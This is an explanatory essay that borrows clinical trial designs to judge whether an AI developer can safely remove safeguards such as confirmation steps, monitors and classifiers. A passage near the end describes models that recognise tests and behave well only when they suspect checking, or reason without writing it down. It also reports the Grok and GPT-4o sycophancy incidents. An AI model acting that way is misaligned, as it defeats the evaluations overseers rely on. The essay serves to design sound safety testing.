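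An AI developer can start with random assignment, because every customer already has the safeguard. But the results of a withdrawal trial apply only to people like those who were still taking the drug. *Aripiprazole in the Maintenance Treatment of Bipolar Disorder* concludes that one such trial could not guide the treatment of most patients with the disorder, and attributes many of the trial's weaknesses to the withdrawal design. In the running example, customers who hated the confirmations may have left long ago, so a test on those who remain might not predict how new customers would behave.

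Results can even differ between people who are starting a drug and people who already take it. On a geriatrics podcast that Smith co-hosts, the deprescribing researcher Mike Steinman gave the example of aspirin. In trials, aspirin did more harm than good for older people who took it to prevent a first heart attack. Yet participants who were already taking aspirin seemed to do better if they continued than if they stopped, possibly because people whom aspirin harmed had already given it up.

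The test also has to happen early. When patients with cystic fibrosis recently gained a much more effective combination of drugs, researchers designed the SIMPLIFY trial to test whether patients could stop two older treatments. *Evaluating the Impact of Stopping Chronic Therapies after Modulator Drug Therapy* explains that the opportunity to run such a trial was already closing, because patients who felt better might stop the old treatments on their own. A better AI model creates the same problem, because once many users have switched off their approval prompts, the developer has lost its comparison group.

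The SIMPLIFY researchers also considered having each patient try both arrangements in turn, which would have needed far fewer people. They decided against it partly because effects of the first period could carry over into the second. Similarly, customers who had spent a month without confirmations might well click through them faster once the confirmations were restored.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show safety

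Most statistical tests start from the assumption that two groups are the same and check for strong evidence against it. A result of "no significant difference" means only that the evidence was not strong enough. The groups may be the same, or the test may have been too small to detect a difference.

*Deprescribing antihypertensive medications in older people*, a review of trials in which patients stopped taking blood-pressure drugs, shows how little a non-significant result can mean. It combined three trials that had recorded heart attacks and found that the odds of a heart attack were 1.32 times as high among people who stopped. The difference was not significant, but the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) ran from 0.30 to 5.92, so stopping could have cut the odds by 70% or raised them to nearly six times the odds among people who continued.

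Suppose the company removed the confirmation step for 100,000 actions and kept it for another 100,000. On average, there would be 0.4 wrong actions with the step and two without it. The company would almost certainly find no significant difference, even though removing the step made wrong actions five times as common. A team that wanted to retire a safeguard could get this result by running a small enough test.

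### The non-inferiority trial

In a non-inferiority trial, researchers reverse the usual starting assumption and presume that the new option is unacceptably worse unless the data show otherwise. A small trial therefore tends to fail, because its confidence interval is too wide to rule out serious harm.

The researchers first choose which harm to count and the largest increase they could accept, called the margin. They randomly assign people to the old or new option, count the harm in each group, and calculate the increase under the new option with its 95% confidence interval. The new option passes only if the whole interval is below the margin. If the true increase equals the margin, the new option has a 2.5% chance of passing.

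The test's result depends on the margin, so the researchers have to fix it before they see any data. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) strongly discourages changing the margin afterwards and warns against choosing one just because a trial of affordable size could meet it.

Suppose the company wants to retire the confirmation step and rely on a monitor. It expects the monitor to catch 80% of wrong actions, as the step does, leaving four per million either way. It sets its margin at four more per million, the largest increase it could accept, which would cost about $4,000 a week at $1,000 per wrong action.

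The company should also compare the margin with the number of wrong actions the step stops. If the step stops 16 per million, a monitor that passes the test keeps at least three quarters of that protection. But if customers reject only 13.6% of wrong actions, as Anthropic's paid testers did, the step stops fewer than three per million. The margin would then be larger than the step's benefit, so a monitor that caught nothing could pass.

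Removing the step without replacing it needs a different margin. The company expects this to add 16 wrong actions per million, so a test with a margin of 16 would fail about 97.5% of the time even if the forecast were exactly right. The company would have to decide whether it could accept a margin of, say, 28. The time saved could tempt it to say yes. The European Medicines Agency doesn't let drug companies widen a margin on the assumption that a product has other advantages. The company can measure the hours it saves instead of assuming them, but the rule is still a sensible warning, since a team that keeps finding savings could justify almost any margin.

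A carelessly run non-inferiority trial is easier to pass. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) describes an imaginary trial whose random assignment goes so wrong that each group ends up with half its patients on each treatment. The groups would look alike however different the treatments were. In the company's test, a bug that left the step on for some of the monitor group would also shrink the measured difference, and so would poor reporting of harm. If the company learned of only half the wrong actions, a true increase of eight per million would look like four. The company could check its reporting by planting known errors in a test account and counting how many are picked up.

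Schumi and Wittes also describe "biocreep", in which each new drug is slightly worse than the last but passes because researchers compare it only with its predecessor. If the company replaced its safeguard four times and each replacement allowed four more wrong actions per million, the rate would reach 20 per million, the same as with no safeguard. The company can prevent this by setting a fixed limit on total harm as well as the margin for each change.

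### Two trials of stopping beta-blockers

Beta-blockers slow the heart and reduce its workload. Doctors prescribe them after heart attacks mainly because of trials from the 1980s, according to *Acute Myocardial Infarction*. Those trials took place before hospitals routinely reopened blocked arteries as emergency treatment. *βeta blocker interruption after uncomplicated myocardial infarction* (2023) points out that nobody had studied long-term use under modern care in patients whose hearts still pumped well. Similarly, an AI developer might test a filter on an old model and then leave it running on every later one.

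Two large trials have since tested stopping beta-blockers. Silvain, Cayla and colleagues report the French trial, ABYSS, in *Beta-Blocker Interruption or Continuation after Myocardial Infarction* (2024). Choi, Kang and colleagues report the South Korean trial, SMART-DECISION, in *Discontinuation of Beta-Blocker Therapy after Myocardial Infarction* (2026). Both trials enrolled stable patients with an ejection fraction of at least 40% and followed them for about three years. The hazard ratio in the table is the rate of events among people who stopped divided by the rate among people who continued. The risk difference for SMART-DECISION comes from PACE-CME's *Discontinuation of long-term beta-blockers in post-MI patients with LVEF ≥40%* (2026).

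| | ABYSS | SMART-DECISION |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 3,698 | 2,540 |
| Events counted | Death, heart attack, stroke, or hospital admission for any cardiovascular reason | Death, heart attack, or hospital admission for heart failure |
| Had an event after stopping | 23.8% | 7.2% (four-year estimate) |
| Had an event while continuing | 21.1% | 9.0% (four-year estimate) |
| Difference, with 95% interval | 2.8 points more (under 0.1 to 5.5 more) | 1.8 points fewer (5.5 fewer to 1.9 more) |
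| Hazard ratio, with 95% interval | 1.16 (1.01 to 1.33) | 0.80 (0.57 to 1.13) |
| Margin | 3 percentage points | Hazard ratio of 1.4 |
| Result | Not shown to be non-inferior | Non-inferior |

ABYSS failed because its interval extended to 5.5 points, beyond the margin of 3. The interval also included increases close to zero, so the result doesn't prove that stopping is unacceptably harmful.

SMART-DECISION would have passed under either trial's margin. ABYSS would have passed under SMART-DECISION's margin, because its hazard-ratio interval ended at 1.33. But that interval started at 1.01, so stopping would have counted as non-inferior even though it was measurably worse than continuing. Schumi and Wittes explain that a large trial can show both that a treatment is worse and that it is not worse by more than the margin.

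The margins differ so much in effect because the ABYSS margin is a difference and the SMART-DECISION margin is a ratio. By a rough calculation, a hazard ratio of 1.4 in ABYSS would have meant about seven more people per 100 having an event, more than twice what the trial allowed. In SMART-DECISION, where events were less common, the same ratio meant between three and four more per 100. *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials* (2019) argues that a single margin is not enough when researchers are unsure how common events will be. It recommends drawing a curve in advance that gives an acceptable margin for each possible event rate.

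Such a curve could have settled one of the arguments about ABYSS. Events were more common than the researchers had expected, and Jane Armitage, who discussed the trial at its presentation, questioned whether the margin could have been wider. MDedge's *Setbacks Identified After Stopping Beta-Blockers* reports that she called the result "slightly inconclusive". Nobody could convincingly widen the margin after seeing the data, but a curve would already have specified how to adjust it.

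The trials also measured different outcomes. In ABYSS, deaths, heart attacks and strokes were almost equally common in both groups, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Assessment of Beta-Blocker Interruption 1 Year After an Uncomplicated Myocardial Infarction*. Among people who stopped taking beta-blockers, 4.1% died, compared with 4.0% of those who continued. Nearly all the difference between the groups came from hospital admissions, at 18.9% for those who stopped and 16.6% for those who continued.

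The cardiologist John Mandrola doubts that those admissions show real harm. Writing in The Hospitalist, he notes that doctors and patients knew who had stopped, and that the most common reason for admission was angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. A doctor worried about a patient who has stopped beta-blockers may order one sooner. Silvain answered that these drugs were developed to reduce coronary disease, so if they work, stopping them should lead to more coronary admissions. Tomas Jernberg, who wrote the accompanying editorial, also thought that stopping might bring back angina.

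ABYSS can't settle this, because the people deciding whether to admit patients knew which group each patient was in. An AI company can avoid this problem more easily. If it counts complaints that support staff judge serious, it can hide from those staff whether each customer had the confirmation step.

SMART-DECISION makes a good case that many stable patients can stop, though it recorded only 132 events, compared with 816 in ABYSS. Joo-Yong Hahn, SMART-DECISION's senior author, concluded only that continuing indefinitely "may not be necessary" for suitable patients, and advised monitoring blood pressure and heart rate in those who stop, according to the American College of Cardiology's *SMART-DECISION*. ABYSS suggests that stopping may still lead to more angina and hospital visits. It also found no improvement in quality of life, which weakens one of the main reasons for stopping.

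### RETREAT-FRAIL and the meaning of a null result

Some trials test whether stopping a drug makes people better off. Benetos (2025) reports one, RETREAT-FRAIL, which enrolled 1,048 residents of 108 French nursing homes. They were 90 years old on average, took at least two blood-pressure drugs, and had low blood pressure. An earlier study had found that residents like these died at twice the rate of others. It had not assigned anyone at random, so it could not show whether the drugs were killing people or sicker people had lower blood pressure and more prescriptions.

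The researchers designed the trial to detect a 25% lower death rate in residents whose doctors gradually reduced their drugs. They found no such benefit. In that group 61.7% died, compared with 60.2% under usual care. The hazard ratio was 1.02, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.21.

Smith was surprised that the paper presented this as a failure to reduce deaths, because he had expected it to conclude that doctors can safely cut these drugs. Mandrola does read it that way in Sensible Medicine's *Evidence, The Elderly and Common Sense*, where he calls it a positive trial and writes that less medication had "no ill effect on any serious outcome". Benetos said on Smith's podcast that the interval was narrow enough to rule out a clinically important difference in deaths.

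The evidence for this reading is fairly good for deaths. The trial recorded 639, and its interval would have met a margin of 1.4 like the one in SMART-DECISION, but nobody had set a margin in advance. At this death rate, a hazard ratio of 1.21 would mean about seven more deaths per 100 residents, which many families would not accept. Mandrola's claim about other serious outcomes goes too far. The interval for major cardiovascular events ran from 0.84 to 1.56, so the trial could not rule out an increase of more than 50%.

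The European Medicines Agency says that researchers should rarely turn a failed attempt to show benefit into a claim of non-inferiority. Besides not setting a margin in advance, they may not have run the trial carefully enough to support that claim. In RETREAT-FRAIL, the average number of drugs fell from 2.6 to 1.5 in the group assigned to reduce them, but it also fell from 2.5 to 2.0 in the usual-care group. Benetos suggests that doctors who looked after residents in both groups may have begun to treat them alike, which would have made the results more similar whatever the drugs' effects. An AI company can reduce this mixing by assigning each organisation as a whole to one arrangement, so that colleagues don't pick up habits from the other.

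There is also a dispute about what the trial removed. Huart and Jouret, in *Reduction of Antihypertensive Treatment in Nursing Home Residents*, note that the number of drugs classed as essential rose from 0.7 to 1.1 in the group reducing treatment. They think doctors may have improved these residents' treatment as well as reducing it. A note in Benetos's paper gives another explanation: the researchers counted any drug a doctor restarted as essential. Either way, the trial tested a policy of reducing drugs under supervision and restarting them when doctors thought it necessary. Similarly, if a company's engineers quietly restored the confirmation step for troublesome customers during a trial, the company could not claim to have shown that removing it was safe.

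### How many cases a test needs

If a test of n cases produces no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/n. If each case has a probability p of causing harm, the chance that none of the n cases does is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. At any higher rate, at least one case would probably have caused harm.

If the company removed the confirmation step for 10,000 actions and saw no wrong ones, it could rule out only error rates above about 300 per million. The real rate without the step is 20 per million, so about 82% of such tests would show no wrong actions. The calculation also assumes that future cases resemble those in the test, which stops being true when somebody posts a new jailbreak.

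Comparing two groups takes many more cases. A standard approximation for a non-inferiority test is:

Cases per group ≈ (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

Here p is the rate of harm expected in both groups and δ is the margin. The 1.96 limits the chance of wrongly passing to 2.5%, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of passing if the two arrangements really are equally safe. For the monitor, p and δ are both four per million, so the company needs about 5.3 million actions in each group. At a million actions a week, the test would use all of the company's traffic for about ten and a half weeks.

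By then, a new model might have replaced the one in the test. Doubling the margin δ would cut the number of cases by three quarters and make the test much shorter. That is another reason for the company to choose the margin before anyone works out how long the test will take.

Each group would have only about 21 wrong actions, and the formula is rough for such small counts. Exact methods, which calculate the probability of each possible count, are better. If the original rate is four per million, a margin of at most four more per million and a margin of at most twice as many both allow up to eight per million. But testing the ratio takes about 11 million actions per group, because the company also has to estimate the original rate precisely.

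The company may also need more actions than the formula suggests because errors cluster. One customer with an oddly organised database might cause five errors. If the company assigns customers to groups, those five are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

Finding the wrong actions could be harder than waiting for them, since nobody can carefully check ten million actions. The company could check only the 5% that are unusually large or unfamiliar, where 15 of the 20 weekly errors occur. Three of those 15 get past the step each week. If the company applied its margin of four extra wrong actions a week to this subset, it would need about 200,000 actions per group. The test would still take about eight weeks, because such actions are uncommon, but reviewers would have 96% fewer actions to check. The company would learn little about routine actions, so it would need other evidence that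 the monitor handles those.

A safeguard with several functions needs a margin for each. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify does this when it tests changes on randomly chosen users. A team hoping to increase music listening, for instance, might also have to show that podcast listening has not fallen by more than a set margin.

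Schultzberg and colleagues show that when a change has to pass all of these tests, each test can keep its usual standard of proof, because an unsafe change would still have to pass the test it ought to fail. But a safe change is more likely to fail at least one test by chance. If the company tested five functions of the confirmation step, and a safe replacement had a 90% chance of passing each test, it would pass all five only 59% of the time (assuming the tests were independent). To raise that to about 90%, the company would need roughly 50% more actions.

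Spotify adds two checks that would suit AI developers. It tests whether each such measure got worse, as well as whether it stayed within its margin. This would flag a result like the one in ABYSS under the wider margin, where stopping met the margin but was measurably worse. It also checks that the groups are the intended sizes, since a mismatch often means the random assignment went wrong.

### What a live test cannot show

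Randomized tests are no use for mitigations that prevent catastrophes. Suppose a classifier prevents one disaster in every ten billion conversations. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need 30 billion conversations without the classifier, and no disaster, to show that the risk without it was no higher than one in ten billion. A disaster would have to happen for the test to reveal that the classifier was necessary.

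Attackers also distort the comparison, because they don't stay in the group they were assigned to. If half of all accounts lack the safeguard, someone who opens five accounts has a 97% chance of getting at least one without it. Attackers would then gather in the unprotected group, and the test would exaggerate the difference between the groups. The test could also understate the effect of removing the safeguard. If attackers don't know about the test, they will behave as though the safeguard were everywhere, and the company won't see the extra attempts that a public removal would attract. A company can't tell from the results which error occurred, so it should not use a live test to estimate a safeguard's value against determined attackers.

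Models can spoil a test too if they recognise it. Suppose a model suspects a test in 80% of simulated tasks and behaves perfectly in those, but takes a wrong action in 1% of the rest. The simulation would show an error rate of 0.2%. If the model never suspected a test in real use, its error rate there would be 1%, five times as high.

This problem is smaller in a live random test, because the model does real work for both groups. The model might still behave differently if its instructions mention that a person will confirm each action. That difference is useful to know about, but it is easy to mistake for an effect of the confirmation step itself.

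The company can roughly gauge how far to trust a simulation by running it with the safeguard on and comparing how often the model attempts errors there and in real use. If the simulated rate is five times lower, the company should not rely on the simulation with the safeguard off either. Similar rates are only mildly reassuring, since a model might misbehave only when nobody is checking its work. Looking for mentions of testing in the model's written reasoning helps a little, but recent models can do a lot of reasoning without writing it down.

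### When live removal is wrong, and what to use instead

The European Medicines Agency thinks researchers may be able to justify giving some patients a placebo when a disease is short-lived or progresses slowly, and a limited time without treatment does no lasting harm. That is a reasonable standard for safeguards too. A company could remove the confirmation step for a random group if its agent's mistakes were reversible, for instance because the company kept deleted files for a week and delayed payments by a day. It should keep the step for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a patient's records to the wrong person.

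Consent is harder to get for these tests than for medical trials. Residents in RETREAT-FRAIL or their representatives agreed to take part, and an independent board reviewed the safety data during the trial. A hospital can agree to test an agent that acts without asking for confirmation, but the patients whose records it handles probably won't know. The problem is worse for misuse, because the likely victims of a fraud or a weapon have no connection to the company.

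*Fool's gold, lost treasures, and the randomized clinical trial* reports that some researchers have questioned whether it is ethical to withdraw a drug that is controlling a patient's cancer just to prove that it works. Switching off a biological-weapons classifier for a random 1% of users would be harder to defend, because it would also endanger everyone else.

A developer that wants to narrow such a classifier can run the new version in shadow mode while the old one keeps blocking, so both judge the same requests with no loss of protection. Suppose the old classifier diverts a million requests a week and the new one would divert 150,000. Experts could read a random 1,000 of the 850,000 requests that the new version would release. If they found nothing dangerous, the upper bound from the 3/n rule would still be 0.3%, or about 2,550 dangerous requests a week. The developer should therefore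 also have experts read the requests that look most worrying, and run attack tests on the new version.

In other cases, the developer can measure an early sign of harm instead of the harm itself. TRED-HF tracked changes on heart scans and restarted treatment before anyone became seriously ill. The company could similarly hold each action the agent proposes for a few minutes, have reviewers check a sample, and stop the wrong ones. This would measure how often the model goes wrong without letting those errors reach anybody. The delay is itself a safeguard, so the company would need to account for it.

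These methods may not provide enough evidence to retire a biological-weapons classifier altogether. When no feasible trial could rule out an important loss of benefit, the European Medicines Agency wants researchers to admit that they can't show non-inferiority. A developer in that position should keep the classifier.

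## Prepare for harm that rebounds after removal

A randomized test can show that removing a safeguard increases harm, but not why. Suppose the company expects wrong actions to rise from 4 a week to 20 when it removes the confirmation step, but they rise to 35. There are three possible explanations, and they call for different responses.

Return of risk means that harm goes back to the level it would have without the safeguard. Here the company forecast that level at 20 a week, which it may or may not accept.

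Harm rebounds when it rises above what it would have been if the company had never used the safeguard. Customers may have given the agent careless instructions because they expected to catch any problem at the confirmation stage. The agent then attempts 35 wrong actions a week, and will continue to until customers relearn to write careful instructions.

A transitional disturbance is trouble that the change itself causes. For example, customers' software might wait for a confirmation that no longer comes, and send payments twice as a result. Wrong actions would reach 35 for two weeks, then settle at 20 as customers fixed their software.

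### The comparison groups that tell them apart

Customers who keep the step can't reveal a rebound, because they show only what happens with the safeguard on. The company also needs customers who never had it. It could get them by randomly assigning new customers to start with or without the step, while randomly removing it for half of its existing customers. The results might look like this (the numbers are illustrative):

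| Group | Wrong actions carried out per million |
|---|---|
| Existing customers who keep the step | 4 |
| Existing customers who lose the step | 35 |
| New customers who start with the step | 6 |
| New customers who start without it | 22 |

New customers make more errors anyway, so the company should compare how much each group's errors increase without the step. The increase is 16 wrong actions per million among new customers and 31 among existing ones. The extra 15 is rebound, disturbance or both. If it fades within weeks, it was probably disturbance, though rebound can also fade as customers rebuild their habits.

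To help separate those two explanations, the company could redesign the confirmation screen for another group of customers without removing it. If their errors also jumped, the disruption from the change would be at least partly to blame.

By the same approximation as in the previous section, this test would need about 3.1 million actions in each of the four groups to detect an extra 15 per million. That is more than twelve weeks of the company's whole traffic, and the test would take much longer in practice because new customers probably account for only a small part of that traffic. Few companies will run it for every safeguard, so it is useful to know when a rebound is likely. Medicine has one well-documented example.

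### Denosumab

The body constantly replaces its bone. Cells called osteoclasts dissolve old bone, and osteoblasts lay down new bone. Osteoclasts need a signalling protein, RANKL, to form and survive. Denosumab, an osteoporosis drug injected every six months, is an antibody that binds to RANKL and blocks its signal. Fewer osteoclasts form, and bone density keeps rising for as long as ten years.

Bisphosphonates, an older class of osteoporosis drugs, lodge in the bone and keep working long after the last dose. By contrast, denosumab has a half-life in the blood of about 26 days, according to *Denosumab Discontinuation and the Rebound Phenomenon* (Anastasilakis, Makras and colleagues, 2021), and once it is gone, nothing restrains the osteoclasts.

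The body also seems to compensate for the drug while it is working. *Mechanisms and management strategies for exacerbated bone loss following denosumab discontinuation* (Yang, Yang and Zeng, 2026) describes several ways this could happen. Immature osteoclasts accumulate because they lack the signal to mature. The body makes more RANKL and less of a natural protein that blocks it. In mice that received a similar drug for two weeks, blood levels of RANKL were 17.6 times those in untreated mice. Tiny cracks also build up in the bone, because osteoclasts normally clear away damaged bone.

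When the drug wears off, many osteoclasts mature at once and the signal driving them is unusually strong. Osteoblasts respond more slowly. In one mouse experiment, their numbers rose about two weeks after osteoclast numbers did, so the animals lost bone faster than they could replace it. Most of this evidence comes from mice, and Yang and colleagues stress that nobody knows how much each mechanism contributes in people.

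The overshoot itself is well established in people. A blood marker of bone breakdown peaks at a median of 63% above its level before treatment, and a marker of bone formation at 47% above. Within a year or two, patients lose most of the bone density they had gained.

It is less obvious that fractures overshoot. *Vertebral Fractures After Discontinuation of Denosumab* (2018) analysed 1,001 women who had stopped the drug during its main trial or that trial's extension. They had 1.2 vertebral fractures per 100 patient-years (100 women followed for a year each) during treatment and 7.1 after stopping. That increase alone doesn't show an overshoot, because the rate was 8.5 among 470 women in the same trial who had stopped taking a placebo. On this measure, the risk had returned to about the untreated level.

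Among women who broke a vertebra after stopping, 61% of those who had taken denosumab broke more than one, compared with 39% of those who had taken the placebo. The difference could be a rebound, but it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

A later analysis of the same trials gives stronger evidence because it separates women by how long they had taken the drug. Those who stopped after more than three years had multiple vertebral fractures at a rate of 7.5 per 100 patient-years, compared with 2.9 for those who stopped sooner and 3.6 for those who stopped a placebo. So short-term users' risk at most returned to the untreated level, while long-term users had about twice the placebo rate. Age could explain some of that gap, since the long-term users were several years older when they stopped.

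Researchers had looked for this problem earlier and missed it. Brown, Roux and colleagues (2013), in *Discontinuation of Denosumab and Associated Fracture Incidence*, compared 327 women who had stopped denosumab with 470 who had stopped a placebo, and found no excess of fractures. Some of the researchers worked for Amgen, which makes the drug. Nobody in their analysis had received more than five doses, and they followed the women for an average of only 0.8 years after the drug's effect had ended. In 2015, doctors began publishing reports of vertebral fractures in patients who had stopped the drug, according to *Trabecular bone deterioration in a postmenopausal female suffering multiple spontaneous vertebral fractures*, and the larger analysis followed.

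The 2013 result may have been correct for the women it covered, since short-term users still look no worse than the placebo group, but it was a poor guide to what would happen to women who stopped after eight years. An AI developer who tests removal on customers who have had a safeguard for a month could make the same mistake about customers who have relied on it for three years.

Doctors now use another drug to protect patients who stop denosumab. For those who took it for up to two and a half years, European guidance suggests bisphosphonate tablets or a single infusion of zoledronate, a strong bisphosphonate. After longer use, it recommends zoledronate six months after the last denosumab injection, then blood tests to decide whether to repeat the infusion. In one group of 66 patients who had taken denosumab for an average of 6.7 years, 80% needed at least two zoledronate infusions in the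 first year. None had a fracture that caused symptoms, though the group was too small to rule out a modest risk.

Weaker follow-on drugs have done badly. *Denosumab for osteoporosis treatment* (Lamy, Everts-Graber and Gonzalez Rodriguez, 2025) cites a study in which 23% of patients who switched to raloxifene had vertebral fractures. People with severe kidney disease have no good way to stop denosumab, because they can't safely take bisphosphonates in the doses they would need. Lamy and colleagues therefore want doctors to think about how a patient will stop denosumab before prescribing it.

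### Acid rebound in people who were never ill

With denosumab, it is hard to separate rebound from the return of the original disease because the patients already had weak bones. *Proton-Pump Inhibitor Therapy Induces Acid-Related Symptoms in Healthy Volunteers After Withdrawal* (Reimer, Sondergaard and colleagues, 2009) reports a Danish trial that avoided this problem by recruiting 120 people who had never been bothered by heartburn or indigestion. Half took esomeprazole, a drug that suppresses stomach acid, for eight weeks and then a placebo for four, without anyone knowing when the switch happened. The others took a placebo for all twelve weeks.

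In the last four weeks, 44% of the drug group had heartburn, acid regurgitation or indigestion, compared with 15% of the placebo group. In the final week, the figures were 21% and 2%. The symptoms were mild to moderate. These people had no illness that could have returned, so the drug had caused the symptoms that doctors prescribe it to treat.

The likely mechanism resembles the one for denosumab. When the stomach contains little acid, the body releases more of the hormone gastrin, which stimulates the cells that drive acid production. Those cells become more active or more numerous, so when the drug stops, the stomach can make more acid than it did before treatment. A patient who felt the effects of the extra acid would naturally conclude that the illness was back and restart the drug. Reimer and colleagues suspect that this helps explain why so many people take these drugs for years.

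Early researchers measured acid too soon and concluded that these drugs caused no acid rebound. The drug's effect lingers, so the excess shows up only after about two weeks, as *The Enterochromaffin-like [ECL] Cell* explains. The length of treatment seems to matter too. *Sustained efficacy following resolution of frequent heartburn with an over-the-counter regimen* found no rebound in the week after a 14-day course at half the dose.

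The result may not carry over to patients. *Problems Associated with Deprescribing of Proton Pump Inhibitors* calls the evidence in people with acid reflux less clear, and cites a trial in which patients whose inflamed esophagus had healed did not get worse heartburn than they had started with.

The Danish design is worth copying because it needs fewer groups than the test above. The company could give some new customers the confirmation step for eight weeks and then remove it, while others never had it. If the first group then made more errors than the second, the step had left them worse off than never having it. Eight weeks may be too short for customers to come to depend on the step, so a reassuring result would be weak evidence about long-standing customers.

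### ANTLER and the dispute over withdrawal

Stopping antidepressants can cause temporary symptoms, including anxiety, poor sleep and low mood. These are also symptoms of depression, so it is hard to tell withdrawal from a relapse.

The British ANTLER trial ran into this problem. *Trial of Discontinuation vs Maintenance of Antidepressants in Primary Care*, by Lewis, Marston and colleagues, describes 478 people enrolled from 150 general practices. All had taken an antidepressant for at least nine months, most for more than three years, and felt well enough to consider stopping. The researchers randomly assigned half to continue and half to come off over one or two months, and gave everyone identical-looking capsules without telling them which they were getting. Within a year, 56% of those who stopped had relapsed, compared with 39% of those who continued.

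In a letter responding to The BMJ's *Half of people who stopped long term antidepressants relapsed within a year* (2021), Mark Horowitz, Joanna Moncrieff and a colleague argued that many of these relapses were really withdrawal. At 12 weeks, people who had stopped reported an average of 3.1 new or worse withdrawal symptoms out of 15, compared with 1.3 among those who continued, and several of those symptoms would also count towards a relapse. The critics calculated that 90% of the difference in relapses between the groups had appeared within 12 weeks of the last dose. They also noted that people stopping fluoxetine, which leaves the body slowly and tends to cause less withdrawal, relapsed about 25% less often than people stopping two of the other drugs.

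The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because real relapses might also cluster soon after people lose a drug's protection. The fluoxetine comparison is stronger evidence, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to different antidepressants, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Both sides can also explain how the trial ended. After a year, average depression scores were nearly the same in the two groups (4.0 and 3.7 on a 27-point scale). The critics took this as a sign that the trouble had been temporary. But 39% of people assigned to stop had gone back to an antidepressant by then, and Lewis and colleagues think this may be why the gap closed.

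Some of the ANTLER relapses were probably withdrawal, but the trial can't show how many. The critics suggested reanalysing the data without counting a relapse in anyone who had significant withdrawal symptoms. That would also exclude real relapses, because poor sleep can be a symptom of either depression or withdrawal. The trial team told another correspondent that they had measured withdrawal symptoms throughout the year, which is true, but those measurements don't distinguish withdrawal from relapse.

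*Continuing antidepressants or not* (Horowitz, Wallis and Moncrieff, 2026) makes the same argument with an analogy. If researchers told some smokers to quit and compared their irritability with that of smokers who continued, cigarettes would appear to prevent irritability. The paper also cites a new meta-analysis in which people who stopped antidepressants gradually with psychological support relapsed no more often than people who continued. This is encouraging for patients who want to stop, but the support may have prevented relapses, so the result doesn't settle what happened in ANTLER. Horowitz has a commercial interest as a co-founder of a clinic that helps people come off antidepressants.

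Horowitz lists several signs that a patient is in withdrawal. The symptoms start soon after the dose falls, are physical as well as emotional, ease quickly when the patient restarts the drug, and build, peak and pass. Some of these signs have counterparts in AI. A disturbance caused by removing a mitigation should begin at once, bring faults unrelated to the harm in question (such as broken software and confused support requests), and then fade. Quick relief is less useful as a sign, because switching a filter back on would also stop a return of risk within minutes.

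### What could cause a rebound in AI

Users and app developers may have dropped their own checks while a mitigation was in place. A company that built on Gemini when Google's filters ran by default had little reason to write its own, and a customer who confirms every deletion may stop keeping backups. This is plausible but conjecture, since no developer has published a count of the checks its customers gave up. The paid testers who rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session went on were losing concentration, which is a different problem. A company could test for dropped checks fairly easily by comparing how many customers keep backups among those who have the confirmation step and those who never had it.

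Staff may have lost the skill of reviewing. There is some evidence of this kind of loss among doctors who used AI to find growths during colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that, at four Polish centres, doctors working without AI found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of the patients they still examined without it afterwards. That fits the definition of rebound, because the doctors did worse without the tool than they had before using it. The study was observational, so a change in the mix of patients or in workload could account for part of the fall. It also concerns an aid to doctors rather than a safeguard on a model, but a moderator who has spent two years letting a classifier make the easy decisions could plausibly lose skill in the same way.

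People might save up requests while a safeguard blocks them. When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier, researchers may have arrived with weeks of questions they had been unable to ask, and people with worse intentions could have been waiting too. This is conjecture, because there are no public figures on whether it happens. A backlog should also run out, so its effect would be temporary rather than a lasting rebound. The developer should track harm per request as well as total harm, because a rush of harmless questions will raise the number of alarms even if nothing has become more dangerous. An increase in attacks after removal isn't necessarily a rebound either, because a company that never had the safeguard might have attracted the same attackers all along.

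Finally, developers may have tuned the model alongside its filter. If the filter always catches a certain kind of answer, training the model to avoid that answer brings no visible improvement, so engineers will work on other problems. Without the filter, the model could then behave worse than an earlier model that never had one. In Anthropic's tests, described earlier, Fable 5.1 without its system prompt handled harmful requests slightly worse than Fable 5 did, which hints at this effect. Anthropic doesn't attribute the drop to reliance on the prompt, and there are other possible causes. A developer could test the idea by training two copies of a small model, one with the filter running and one without, and comparing them with the filter off.

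If habits and skills decay gradually, removing a safeguard that has run for years should cause a bigger rebound than removing one that has run for weeks, as happens with the osteoporosis drug denosumab. Nobody has tested this for AI.

### Cases of harm after a developer loosened a restriction

The best-known case is Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. In early July 2025, xAI added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the line and took down posts. In an apology on 12 July, xAI said the cause was a change to code outside the model, which had been live for 16 hours. xAI said the change had given Grok old instructions, including not to fear offending politically correct people and to match the tone of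 the post it was answering, which led it to echo extremist users.

Grok's behaviour would count as a return of risk if it matched how the model behaves with no instruction on the subject, and as a rebound if it was worse. xAI published no such comparison. The most likely explanation is neither, because xAI had not only removed a restraint but also added instructions that pushed the model towards offence. xAI could have separated the effects of the removal and the addition by running the same posts through Grok with the old prompt, with the cautious lines deleted, and with the new lines added.

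OpenAI had a similar problem that April, when an update made GPT-4o so eager to please that it endorsed users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. It later explained that it had started rewarding the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and that this and other changes had weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery. Again the developer weakened a restraint and added an incentive for the unwanted behavior in the same release, so the case can't show how much harm the weaker restraint caused by itself.

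The closest case with published rates comes from social media. In January 2025 Meta announced that its automated filters would focus on serious violations and leave milder ones for users to report. For the first quarter, Meta reported that violent and graphic material made up about 0.09% of views on Facebook, up from 0.06–0.07%, and that mistaken removals in the United States had fallen by about half. The change appears to have let a small amount of harm return in exchange for far fewer mistaken removals, but how much of the rise it caused is unclear. Meta attributed part of the rise to people posting more of this material, and it published no figures for a group of users who kept the old filtering.

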